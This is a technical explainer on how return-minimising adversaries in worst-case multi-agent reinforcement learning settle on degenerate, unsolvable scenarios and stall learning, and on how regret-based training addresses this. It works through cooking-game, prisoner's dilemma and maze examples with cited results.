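# Degenerate scenario distributions in worst-case training of multi-agent systems

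## What is worst-case training over scenarios, and when is a distribution of scenarios degenerate?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error to act alongside other decision-makers, whether programs or people. Such a program usually does well with the partners and opponents it practised with but can do badly with unfamiliar ones. Worst-case training is meant to prevent this. The program, called the learner, practises in a range of situations, while a second algorithm, the adversary, decides how often each situation comes up and favours those in which the learner scores worst. A characteristic failure of this method is that the adversary can settle on situations in which nobody could score well, which makes the practice worthless.

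A cooking game illustrates the problem. Two cooks share a kitchen with two rooms joined by a single doorway. The ingredients are in one room, and the stove and serving hatch are in the other. The learner practises with four partners: a skilled chef, one who stands idle in a corner, one who blocks the doorway for most of the game but steps aside near the end, and one who blocks it throughout. With the last partner, no soup reaches the hatch, so the learner scores zero whatever it does. An adversary rewarded for low scores has an incentive to schedule this partner repeatedly, but the learner can't improve from those games because every behaviour gets the same score.

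### Unfamiliar partners and cooking games

Much of the research on this failure belongs to ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of building agents that can cooperate without prior coordination. The learner cannot agree on roles with its teammates beforehand or change how they behave, but it can assume that they want the common task to succeed.

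A common way to train game-playing programs is self-play, in which the learner practises with copies of itself. When one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play tends to produce robust players, because an unfamiliar opponent's mistakes can only help them. In a shared task, a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give a small example in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. An agent expects its partner to play well and heads for an outcome worth 8 to both, but the partner errs and both get 1, the worst result in the game. They measured the effect in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that they built, where two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, plate the soup and serve it for a shared reward of 20 points. Agents trained by self-play scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse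 when paired with a program that imitated human players.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) includes the cooking game in a larger test suite, with over 50 environments and over 250 test situations. In most of the test situations, the learner plays with partners it did not train with. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) still tests with held-out partners, using kitchens from OvercookedV2, a successor to the original game.

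### Scenarios

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) treats each line-up of partners as a separate environment. The setting is a game with $m$ players that lasts $T$ steps. At each step, every player sees its own partial view of the state, picks an action and receives a reward, and a transition function $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns a player's history of observations and actions into probabilities for its next action.

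A scenario is a pair $\sigma = (c, \pi^b)$. Copies of the learner fill $c$ of the seats, and fixed background players with policies $\pi^b$ fill the other $m-c$. Because the background players are fixed, one can average over what they do:

$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s, a^f) = \sum_{a^b} P(s' \mid s, a^f, a^b)\prod_i \pi^b_i(a^b_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $a^f$ stands for the actions of the learner's copies, $a^b$ for those of the background players, and $h_i$ for what background player $i$ has seen and done so far. The result is a new transition function in which the background players are part of the learner's environment, so a cook who never leaves the doorway has the same effect on the learner as a wall.

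With two seats and ten background policies, there are eleven scenarios. The learner plays with a different background policy in ten of them and fills both seats in the other, which is called self-play. With nine seats and the same ten policies, there are 43,758 scenarios, even if we count line-ups that differ only in seating order as one scenario.

### Return, regret and the worst case

The return of a policy in a scenario is the total reward it can expect, averaged over the learner's copies:

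$$U(\pi,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} r_{i,t}\right]$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward of copy $i$ at step $t$. The background players' rewards do not count, a convention from the first Melting Pot paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). A best response to a scenario is a policy with the highest possible return there, and that return is the best achievable return, $U^*(\sigma) = \max_\pi U(\pi,\sigma)$. Regret is the shortfall: $R(\pi,\sigma) = U^*(\sigma) - U(\pi,\sigma)$. Invented scores for a half-trained learner in the two-room kitchen make these concrete.

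| Partner | Best achievable return | Learner's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled chef | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| Idle in a corner | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| In the doorway until near the end | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| In the doorway throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scenario distribution $\beta$ gives each scenario $\sigma$ a probability $\beta(\sigma)$ of appearing in training, and the learner's expected return under it is $U(\pi,\beta) = \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\,U(\pi,\sigma)$. If each of the four partners has probability 1/4, this learner's expected return is 35 points a game and its expected regret is 55.

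Worst-case return training replaces the fixed distribution with an adversary:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\beta}\ U(\pi,\beta)$$

The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return when the adversary chooses the scenario distribution that minimizes that return. Worst-case regret training instead minimizes expected regret under the distribution that maximizes it, $\min_\pi \max_\beta \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma) R(\pi,\sigma)$, and needs an estimate of the best achievable return in every scenario.

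The worst-case objective is appealing because nobody knows which partners the learner will meet after training. The usual practice is to sample training partners uniformly, which gives the best average over that particular mix but does not guarantee a good score with any one partner. A policy that scores 220 in ten scenarios and 0 in the eleventh still averages 200. A high average is not enough where a single very bad outcome is unacceptable, as in surgery, an example from Villin and colleagues.

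They measured the difference in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, which is small enough to compute exactly. In each round, both players get 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The learner trained with nine fixed partners and with itself. Uniform sampling gave a higher average return than worst-case return training, 8.54 against 7.69, but its lowest return in any scenario was 2.00. The worst-case policy earned at least 3.00 in every scenario, and 3.00 is the most a player can earn with a partner who always defects. In Circuit, a Melting Pot kitchen, the learner trained with uniform sampling had a return close to 0 in its worst training scenario.

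The adversary chooses a distribution over scenarios because the learner's policy changes in response. If the policy were fixed, the single worst scenario would be enough. Suppose two cooks share a ring-shaped corridor, where they collide unless they walk the same way round. One possible partner always walks clockwise and the other always anticlockwise. The learner must choose a direction before it sees which partner it has, and it scores 100 points for a match and 0 for a collision. A learner that always walks clockwise scores 0 with the anticlockwise partner, while one that tosses a coin expects 50 with either. An adversary that picks each partner half the time limits every policy to an expected 50. The two sides therefore balance at 50, and neither gains by knowing the other's strategy. Villin and colleagues show that such a balance point exists whenever the set of background policies is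 finite. The policy at that point expects at least the balance value under every other mixture of the training scenarios.

That guarantee covers only the training scenarios. For an unseen partner who behaves within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some training partner, they prove a looser guarantee, which subtracts $\varepsilon T^2 \lVert\rho\rVert_\infty / 2$ points, where $\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty$ is the largest reward in a single step. In the three-round dilemma with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the subtracted term is 11.25 points, more than the 3 points secured in training, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. The policy still scored 3.00 at worst when tested on a population of 512 new partners, so the bound explains little of its practical robustness, at least in this game.

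Worst-case return training also ignores how likely each scenario is. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026), a study of team games against an opposing side of unknown type, criticizes this because the adversarial distribution may concentrate on the hardest type, and the resulting strategy can be too pessimistic for ordinary conditions. This is a drawback even when agents can learn something from every scenario.

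### Degenerate, low-ceiling and merely hard

A scenario is degenerate when every policy gets the same return in it, whether high or low: $U(\pi_1,\sigma) = U(\pi_2,\sigma)$ for all $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small matrix game in which one player has an action that leaves its partner with −1 whatever the partner does. A teammate who always takes that action makes the scenario degenerate, as does the cook who never leaves the doorway. Every policy has zero regret in a degenerate scenario, because every policy already gets the best achievable return.

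A scenario distribution is degenerate when all or nearly all of its weight lies on degenerate scenarios. "Nearly all" has no sharp cutoff, since a learner that meets the permanent blocker in 99 games out of 100 can still learn from the remaining game, at roughly a hundredth of the speed.

Statisticians also call a distribution degenerate when all its weight is on a single point, and *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) uses the word this way in the phrase "degenerate beliefs". A distribution can be degenerate in either sense without being degenerate in the other. One that always picks the skilled chef is degenerate in the statistical sense, but the learner can still learn plenty from it. An even split between two cooks who block the doorway in different postures is not degenerate in the statistical sense, because its weight is on two points,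 but the learner can learn nothing from either cook.

Some scenarios come close to degenerate without meeting the definition. The cook who steps aside near the end leaves time for one soup, so returns differ between policies by at most 20 points. The partner who always defects in the three-round dilemma comes from a real experiment. Returns against it run from 0 to 3, while a partner who always cooperates allows up to 15. These are low-ceiling scenarios, in which even the best response earns little. The cutoff for a low ceiling is a choice. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025), a method for generating training teammates, counts a teammate as competent if the team it forms with its best response earns at least a threshold $K$. With $K = 50$, the idle cook listed in the table is competent and both cooks in the doorway fail.

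The idle cook, by contrast, makes a scenario hard but solvable. Agapiou and colleagues include a partner who never moves or helps in three of their two-player kitchens, including Circuit, and there the learner can cook, plate and serve alone once it stops waiting for help. Villin and colleagues tested policies on two of these kitchens and reported each policy's score in its worst Melting Pot scenario. A random policy scored 0, while their worst-case return policy scored 224.9, about eleven soups. A learner's current score of zero is therefore no evidence that a scenario is degenerate. The scenario is degenerate only if no other policy would score differently, and checking that may take a separate training run.

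Whether a policy can succeed with a motionless partner depends on the kitchen. In the layout that Carroll and colleagues call Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone, so every policy would score zero with an idle partner. Agapiou and colleagues list no idle partner for that kitchen. The original ad hoc teamwork challenge, which Peter Stone and his co-authors set in 2010, also excludes such pairings. As quoted by Mirsky and colleagues, it concerns tasks to which the teammates "are all individually capable of contributing". The max-min formula contains no such condition, so whoever assembles the set of scenarios has to supply it.

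### When the surroundings vary

These definitions also apply when training varies the environment instead of the other agents. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this setting unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses their values to suit the learner's current ability. Choosing them at random, known as domain randomisation, seldom produces an intricate maze and gives no guarantee about any particular difficult one. An adversary that chooses them to minimise the learner's return tends to wall off the goal, as in the blocked doorway example.

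Dennis and colleagues also connect these ways of choosing to much older rules for decisions under ignorance, where the decision-maker has no probabilities to use. Random choice corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, worst-case return corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and worst-case regret corresponds to the rule Leonard Savage proposed.

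## Why does the adversary choose scenarios where every policy does badly, and why does learning then stop?

The worst-case return objective rewards the adversary for lowering the learner's return, whether or not the learner can improve in the chosen scenario. The adversary therefore has no incentive to avoid a scenario where every policy does badly. As it moves probability onto that scenario, the learner's updates shrink, and they stop once all the probability is there.

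### An average and its smallest term

A fixed policy has a fixed return in each scenario, so its expected return, an average weighted by the scenario distribution $\beta$, is linear in $\beta$. Moving a tenth of the probability from one scenario to another changes the expected return by a tenth of the difference between the two returns. An average can't fall below its smallest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is there:

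$$\min_\beta U(\pi,\beta) = \min_\sigma U(\pi,\sigma)$$

An adversary that chooses after seeing the learner's policy therefore needs only one scenario to minimize the learner's score. In the two-room kitchen, the half-trained learner scores 0 both with the cook who blocks the doorway until near the end and with the cook who blocks it throughout, so the adversary can use either. Once the learner can deliver a soup after the doorway clears, only the cook who blocks it throughout keeps the score at 0.

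In training, the learner and the adversary adjust at the same time, so the better model is a game with simultaneous moves. Such a game has a value if the order of moves doesn't affect the result, meaning $\max_\pi \min_\beta U(\pi,\beta) = \min_\beta \max_\pi U(\pi,\beta)$. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the game has a value when the set of environments is finite, the game has a fixed length, and there are finitely many states and actions. Their proof starts by counting policies. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each history the player could face, and a finite game has finitely many histories. The three-round prisoner's dilemma has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories with two actions at each, so it has $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million, deterministic policies.

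A policy that randomises during play is equivalent to a lottery over these deterministic policies, because the player could toss all its coins before the game and then follow the resulting plan. If $\varphi(d)$ is the probability that the lottery gives to deterministic policy $d$, the expected return becomes

$$U(\pi,\beta) = \sum_d \sum_\sigma \varphi(d)\,\beta(\sigma)\,U(d,\sigma)$$

This is a payoff table with one row for each deterministic policy and one column for each scenario. The learner chooses probabilities for the rows and the adversary for the columns. Every finite table of this kind has a value, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem.

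Villin and colleagues extend the proof from environments to scenarios, but the lottery step can fail when copies of the learner fill several seats. In the ring-shaped corridor, two copies of a learner that picks its direction by coin toss collide half the time and score 50 points on average. The lottery formula gives 100, because two copies never collide if both always walk clockwise or both always walk anticlockwise. The formula is correct only if the copies share their coin tosses. In training, Villin and colleagues fill the other seats with older, frozen versions of the learner, which approximately restores the case of one learner in a fixed environment.

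### The kitchen with and without a blocker

The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum value, and a single scenario can reduce the value to the lowest score in the game. Suppose a learner can follow either cooking routine A, which suits a partner who works on the left side of the kitchen, or routine B, which suits one who works on the right. A third partner blocks the doorway throughout.

| Partner | Return of A | Return of B |
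|---|---|---|
| Works on the left | 10 | 4 |
| Works on the right | 2 | 8 |
| Blocks the doorway | 0 | 0 |

Before the blocker is added, a learner that plays A with probability $x$ expects $10x + 4(1-x) = 4 + 6x$ with the left-working partner and $2x + 8(1-x) = 8 - 6x$ with the right-working one. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $x = 1/3$, where the learner expects 6 with either partner. The adversary's best distribution is an even split between the two partners, under which A earns $(10+2)/2 = 6$ and B earns $(4+8)/2 = 6$.

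Against an even split, the learner expects a return of 6 whatever it plays, but the adversary's ability to respond keeps the learner at the one-third mixture. If the learner drifts to $x = 1/2$, the adversary switches to the right-working partner and the return falls to 5. If the learner drifts to $x = 0$, the adversary switches to the left-working partner and the return falls to 4.

With the blocker in the set, the threat is gone. Every value of $x$ gives a worst-case return of 0, so the value of the game is 0 and every policy is optimal. A learner that always plays A is optimal, although it earns 2 with a partner who would have let it earn 8. It has a guarantee that no mixture of the three partners will bring its expected return below 0, which is true and empty, since every other policy has the same guarantee. The adversary, on the other hand, has exactly one optimal distribution, with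 all its weight on the blocker, because any weight elsewhere would let the learner earn something. (Under worst-case regret the blocker drops out, since no policy has any regret there.)

The same reasoning applies to any game in which some scenario gives every policy the lowest return available anywhere. How much damage a degenerate scenario does depends on the level of its fixed return. Replace the blocker with a partner who makes every policy earn exactly $k$:

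| Fixed return $k$ | Value of the game | Optimal probability of playing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 5 | 5 | anything from 1/6 to 1/2 |
| 7 | 6 | exactly 1/3 |

At $k = 5$, the learner must still earn at least 5 with each of the other partners, which rules out both pure routines. At $k = 7$, the adversary gains nothing by choosing the degenerate partner, so the solution is the same as without it. The definition of a degenerate scenario covers all three cases, but only a low fixed return harms training on worst-case return.

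A low-ceiling scenario causes a related problem. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 2 with the third partner. The learner earns less with this partner than with the others for every $x$, so the adversary puts all its weight on this partner. The worst-case return is then $2 - x$, which is highest when the learner always plays B. The learner still learns to prefer B, but it earns only 4 with the left-working partner, with whom the one-third mixture earned 6.

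Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version for varied environments, which they call levels. Let $\alpha$ be the best achievable return in the levels that the adversary plays. Some optimal worst-case policy performs as well as possible in those levels but, in each of the others, earns only the smallest possible return that is at least $\alpha$. If one of the levels is impossible, $\alpha$ is 0, and a policy that fails everywhere can be optimal. The objective doesn't distinguish between this policy and a better one, so which one training finds is left to chance.

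In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, the adversary settled on the partner who always defects, which removed cooperative partners from training. Villin and colleagues report that the resulting policy had not learned how to respond when an opponent cooperated. Its largest regret in any training scenario was 9.00 points, compared with 4.97 for the policy trained with uniform sampling. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could match this policy's worst-case return with lower regret, as one would expect if the worst-case objective ignores any return above the best achievable in the least rewarding scenario.

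### An old complaint about maximin

Statisticians used worst-case distributions long before multi-agent training existed. MacTutor, an archive of mathematical biographies, traces them to a 1939 paper by Wald, which introduced the principle of minimising the maximum risk (a decision rule's expected loss) and the "least favorable a priori distribution". The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Least-favourable distribution* defines this as a prior distribution that maximises the risk. Wald developed the theory in his 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) explains that he treated a statistical decision as a zero-sum game against a malevolent Nature.

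Savage soon objected to Wald's criterion. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) recounts that he found it too conservative and proposed his regret rule in a 1951 review essay on Wald's book. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) quotes him calling the criterion "ultrapessimistic". Part of his complaint was that a decision-maker following it could ignore evidence.

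Suppose an old medical treatment is worth 0, a new one could be worth anything from −1 to 1, and a trial gives imperfect evidence about the new one. A rule that adopts the new treatment after good results will sometimes adopt it when it is harmful, so the rule's expected value is negative in that case. A rule that never adopts it always earns 0. No rule can guarantee more than 0, because no rule can earn more than that when the new treatment is harmful. Under maximin, the best choice is therefore to keep the old treatment whatever the trial shows. The harmful cases are like low-ceiling scenarios, because no policy can earn more than 0 in them, and they determine which policy is used in all the other cases.

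*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) derives "no-data rules" of this kind under maximin and credits Charles Manski with a similar result in 2004. It is disputed whether minimax regret avoids this problem. Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that it can also make a decision-maker ignore information, as Sadler recalls in *Minimax and the value of information* (2015). The 2023 paper cites several results more favourable to regret and concludes that, for state spaces that describe real decisions, excessive pessimism is more of a concern with maximin.

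Kleine Buening and colleagues (2023) take the worst-case prior from minimax-Bayes, an approach in James Berger's 1985 textbook on statistical decision theory. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis had already applied this prior to sequential decisions in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014), with Nature choosing a distribution over environments. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that an unrestricted choice can lead to absurd solutions, since "nature could pick a prior so that all rewards are zero", and they turned to regret for that reason. Villin and colleagues give the same warning about partners and add that the policy then learns nothing.

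### How the updates vanish

Learning stops because of how learning algorithms update policies. An empty objective alone doesn't explain it, since a learner could in principle satisfy the worst-case guarantee and keep improving with the other partners.

Most of these algorithms are policy-gradient methods. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the algorithm repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. Because the expected return is a weighted sum over scenarios, so is its gradient:

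$$\nabla_\theta U(\pi_\theta,\beta) = \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\,\nabla_\theta U(\pi_\theta,\sigma)$$

In a degenerate scenario the return is the same for all $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. The more probability the adversary gives to such scenarios, the less weight the other scenarios have in the learner's update. In practice the algorithm estimates gradients from sampled games. If every game in a degenerate scenario ends at exactly 0, the estimate is also zero. If the score varies by luck, individual estimates can differ from zero, but they are noise and average to zero.

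The adversary updates its distribution by the same method in the opposite direction. Villin and colleagues use this procedure, called gradient descent-ascent, starting from a uniform distribution. The gradient of expected return with respect to a scenario's probability is the return in that scenario, so the adversary takes the most probability from the scenarios in which the learner scores best. It then replaces the result with the nearest valid probability distribution.

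Suppose the adversary divides its weight between a solvable scenario and an impossible one. In the solvable scenario, the learner succeeds with probability $p$ and earns 1 point for success. In the impossible one, it always earns 0. Let $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, a standard way to turn an unrestricted parameter into a probability, and let $b$ be the weight on the solvable scenario. The expected return is $bp$. At each step, the learner adds the derivative of this return with respect to $\theta$, which is $b\,p(1-p)$, to $\theta$. The adversary takes a step of size 0.5 and adjusts the weights back to a valid distribution, which together move $0.25p$ of weight from the solvable scenario to the impossible one.

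Start at $p = 0.1$, which means $\theta = -2.197$, and $b = 0.5$. The learner adds $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.045$ to $\theta$, which raises $p$ to 0.104. The adversary takes 0.025 from $b$, leaving 0.475. Repeating the two updates gives:

| Step | Success probability $p$ | Weight on the solvable scenario $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.394 |
| 8 | 0.133 | 0.271 |
| 12 | 0.146 | 0.132 |
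| 15 | 0.150 | 0.021 |
| 16 | 0.151 | 0.000 |

At the sixteenth step the adversary's update would take $b$ below zero, so $b$ stops at zero. The learner's update is then zero, and $p$ stays at 0.151 however long training continues. With the weights held at an even split, the same learner would pass $p = 0.9$ after about 53 steps. If the adversary's step size is a tenth as large, learning still stops, but later, with $p$ at about 0.7 when $b$ reaches zero.

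Improvement on the solvable scenario makes learning stall sooner, because the adversary reduces that scenario's weight in proportion to $p$. In the kitchen without a blocker, this kind of reweighting does little harm. If the adversary gives a partner little weight and the learner gets worse at playing with that partner, the return there drops below the others and the adversary raises the partner's weight again. With the blocker, the solvable scenario can't regain weight this way, because its return can't fall below 0. The stall is permanent unless the trainer intervenes, for example by reserving a minimum share of games for every scenario.

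Better optimisation would not help, because the end point, with $b = 0$ and $p = 0.151$, already solves the worst-case game, as does every other value of $p$ paired with $b = 0$. Convergence guarantees for gradient descent-ascent in games with finitely many scenarios ensure only that the algorithm gets close to a point where the worst-case objective is flat. With an impossible scenario in the set, the worst-case return is 0 for every policy, so the objective is flat everywhere and the untrained policy already satisfies this condition.

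Learning can also stall without gradients. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis use a multiplicative-weights method, which gives each complete policy in a list a weight that sets how often the learner plays it. In each round, Nature picks the worst distribution for the current mixture, and the algorithm multiplies each policy's weight by $1 + \ell U$, where $U$ is the policy's return under Nature's choice and $\ell$ is a learning rate of at most 1/2. For routines A and B, we divide the returns by 10 to fit the method's scale, set $\ell = 1/2$ and start with equal weights. Without the blocker, Nature picks the right-working partner. A's weight is multiplied by 1.1 and B's by 1.4, so the probability of playing A drops from 0.50 to 0.44, towards the solution at one third. With the blocker, Nature picks the blocker and both factors are exactly 1, so the learner keeps playing each routine half the time.

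The hand calculation assumes that the adversary has exact returns and full control of the distribution. In experiments with learned adversaries, training stalls to varying degrees. Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot while an adversary applied twisting forces to its joints. They first limited the forces to a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the limit to full strength over 300 iterations. At full strength the adversary could make the task unsolvable, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. The policy also did poorly when they tested it with changed mass and friction, which suggests that the zero reward under attack was not hiding continued improvement.

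In their maze experiments the harm was milder. The learner trained against a return-minimising adversary ended up solving mazes about as long as a learner trained on random mazes could. It succeeded in 10% of trials in a hand-designed labyrinth, where the learner trained on random mazes never succeeded, but it never solved a harder maze. The adversary had to learn by trial and error to place walls, so it probably produced some solvable mazes along the way that the learner could practise on.

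### Solvable scenarios that give no signal

The gradient estimate can be zero even in a scenario the learner could solve. Many tasks have sparse rewards, where the learner scores nothing until it completes the whole job. For example, a cook who never reaches the serving hatch scores zero whether its partner is helpful or permanently blocks the way. With the helpful partner, a better policy exists, but the learner's games contain no evidence of it.

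Simple formulas for this come from research on training language models, where a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. It scores each attempt by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. If all the attempts get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $K$ independent attempts, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. For 16 attempts, *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates this probability as 0.185 at $p = 0.1$, 0.028 at $p = 0.2$ and 0.0033 at $p = 0.3$.

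A group in which every attempt succeeds also has no differences to learn from. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, therefore gives the chance of a useful group of $G$ attempts as

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

The chance that a group of eight is useful is highest at $p = 1/2$, where it is 99%. It falls to 7.7% at $p = 0.01$ and 0.8% at $p = 0.001$. *ENVS* points out that replaying old successes can't help with a task the learner has never solved, because there are none to replay.

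Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, tested whether practice on easier problems eventually brings hard ones within reach. They used 2,000 competition mathematics problems and a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which failed all 64 attempts on 147 of the problems. They then trained the model on the full set for 1,200 steps, with eight attempts at a problem each time. The share of the 147 that it could solve at least once in eight tries rose to about 24% within the first 300 to 400 steps and then levelled off, and more than 75% were still unsolved at the end.

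Most of those problems were solvable in principle. Zhu and Han had a stronger model write out solutions and showed the small model part of each one as a hint. Without hints, the small model solved 2.2% of the 147 problems at least once in eight tries. With the first quarter of a solution it solved 34.0%, and with the whole solution 85.4%. Their best method, which trained on 128 of these problems and gradually withdrew the hints, scored slightly higher on average across nine benchmarks than ordinary training on all 2,000 (47.3 against 44.3). Problems that currently yield no training signal can therefore be among the most useful, if the trainer can find a way to produce a first success.

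An adversary that minimises return makes this shortage worse, because it picks the scenarios in which the learner currently scores nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on a mouse searching a maze for cheese. They took three training methods that store past levels in a buffer and replay those with the highest estimated regret, and made them replay the levels with the lowest recent return instead. The buffers quickly filled with levels on which the mouse scored zero. Under most training conditions, around 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels with the cheese in its usual corner. The trained policies performed poorly on every kind of level, including ordinary ones.

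Unsolvable mazes can't be the whole explanation, since around a fifth of the mazes in the buffer were solvable and the mouse failed to learn from those too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the main cause was that the current policy earned no reward, whether or not the cheese was reachable. Separating the two causes would take a further run without the unsolvable mazes. If they are right, removing every degenerate scenario would not be enough to prevent a stall when rewards are sparse, because the adversary could still fill the training games with solvable mazes in which the mouse has yet to find the cheese.

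## Does training on regret instead of return solve the problem?

Training on regret removes the adversary's incentive to choose degenerate scenarios, provided the regret values are accurate. Calculating them accurately requires the best achievable return in every scenario, which takes a lot of computation to find, so most methods estimate it. A poor estimate can lead the adversary to skip scenarios that the learner needs to practise, or to return to ones where no policy can do well.

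### Why the adversary drops the blocker

In a degenerate scenario, the best response does no better than the learner, so regret is zero. An adversary that maximises regret therefore gains nothing by choosing such a scenario, and moves probability to scenarios in which the learner could do better.

Using regret instead of return changes only the adversary's training. The best achievable return doesn't depend on the learner's parameters $\theta$, so the step that lowers expected regret fastest also raises expected return fastest. In the algorithm of Villin and colleagues, the learner makes the same update whether the game uses regret or return.

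In the earlier example, the learner stalled at a success probability of $p = 0.151$ because the adversary moved all the weight to an impossible scenario. The learner's regret is $1-p$ in the solvable scenario and 0 in the impossible one, so a regret-maximising adversary with the same starting point and step sizes moves $0.25(1-p)$ of weight towards the solvable scenario at each step. The weight on the solvable scenario rises from 0.5 to 0.725, then 0.949, then 1, and the learner passes $p = 0.9$ after about 28 steps.

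This is a special case of an invariance. Add a constant $c_\sigma$ to every policy's return in scenario $\sigma$. The best achievable return rises by the same amount, so regret is unchanged:

$$\big(U^*(\sigma) + c_\sigma\big) - \big(U(\pi,\sigma) + c_\sigma\big) = R(\pi,\sigma)$$

Worst-case return has no such protection. Suppose the right-working partner in the kitchen also earns the team 10 points on its own, whatever the learner does. With this partner, routine A now earns 12 and routine B earns 18. With the left-working partner, A still earns 10 and B still earns 4. The bonus leaves the regret game unchanged, but the left-working partner now always gives the lower score, so a learner that maximises worst-case return plays A all the time and gives up 6 points whenever it meets the right-working partner.

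Adding a constant to every return in a scenario leaves regret unchanged, but rescaling the returns does not. If each soup made with the right-working partner counted double, the regrets with that partner would double and the solution would change. A designer who trains on regret can ignore differences between scenarios that raise or lower every policy's return equally, but still has to decide how much a point in one scenario is worth in another.

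### The kitchen again, scored by regret

Subtracting each return in the earlier kitchen table from the best return in its row gives the regrets.

| Partner | Best achievable return | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on the left | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Works on the right | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Blocks the doorway | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that plays A with probability $x$ has expected regret $6(1-x)$ with the left-working partner and $6x$ with the right-working one. It minimizes its worst-case regret at $x = 1/2$, where both equal 3. The adversary's only optimal distribution is an even split between these two partners, with no weight on the blocker because that would lower the regret the adversary can force. The learner now has one optimal policy, whereas every value of $x$ was optimal in the return game with the blocker.

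This policy still differs from the one that maximises worst-case return once somebody has removed the blocker by hand.

| Objective | Probability of A | Return, left | Return, right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return, blocker removed | 1/3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Worst-case regret | 1/2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The policy trained on worst-case return guarantees 6 points with either cooperative partner. The policy trained on regret guarantees only 5, but it never scores more than 3 points below the best possible score. So training on regret isn't equivalent to training on worst-case return with the hopeless scenarios removed. Someone who needs a minimum score would be right to prefer the return-trained policy.

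Regret also limits the influence of low-ceiling scenarios. If no return is below zero, regret in a scenario can't exceed its best achievable return, so the cook who steps aside near the end can contribute at most 20 points of regret. With the low-ceiling partner who allowed 1 point for A and 2 for B, the learner's regret is $x$, or half a point at $x = 1/2$. The adversary ignores this partner, so the solution doesn't change. Under worst-case return, the same partner made the learner always play B.

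### What the regret game guarantees

The regret game has a value for the same reason as the return game. Replacing each return in the payoff table with the corresponding regret gives another finite table, so von Neumann's theorem still applies. Under every mixture of the training scenarios, the solution policy's expected regret is therefore at most the value of the game. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends the result for single-agent environments to random rewards. It also proves a version for continuous states and actions, which requires, among other conditions, that regret is bounded and varies continuously with the environment.

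In Villin and colleagues' three-round prisoner's dilemma, training on regret instead of worst-case return reduced the policy's largest regret over the training scenarios from 9.00 points to 3.79. It also reduced the policy's lowest return from 3.00 to 2.26. The partner who always defects can cause at most 3 points of regret, so this partner no longer dominates training.

Results with the 512 unfamiliar partners were more mixed. The regret-trained policy again had the lower worst-case regret, 4.35 against 9.00, but also the lower average return, 7.96 against 8.34. In the cooking games, too, the policy trained on worst-case return had the higher average. The theoretical bound for unfamiliar partners is looser for regret than for return. It adds $\varepsilon T^2\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty$ to the regret secured in training. That term is 22.5 points here, more than the maximum possible score of 15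 in three rounds.

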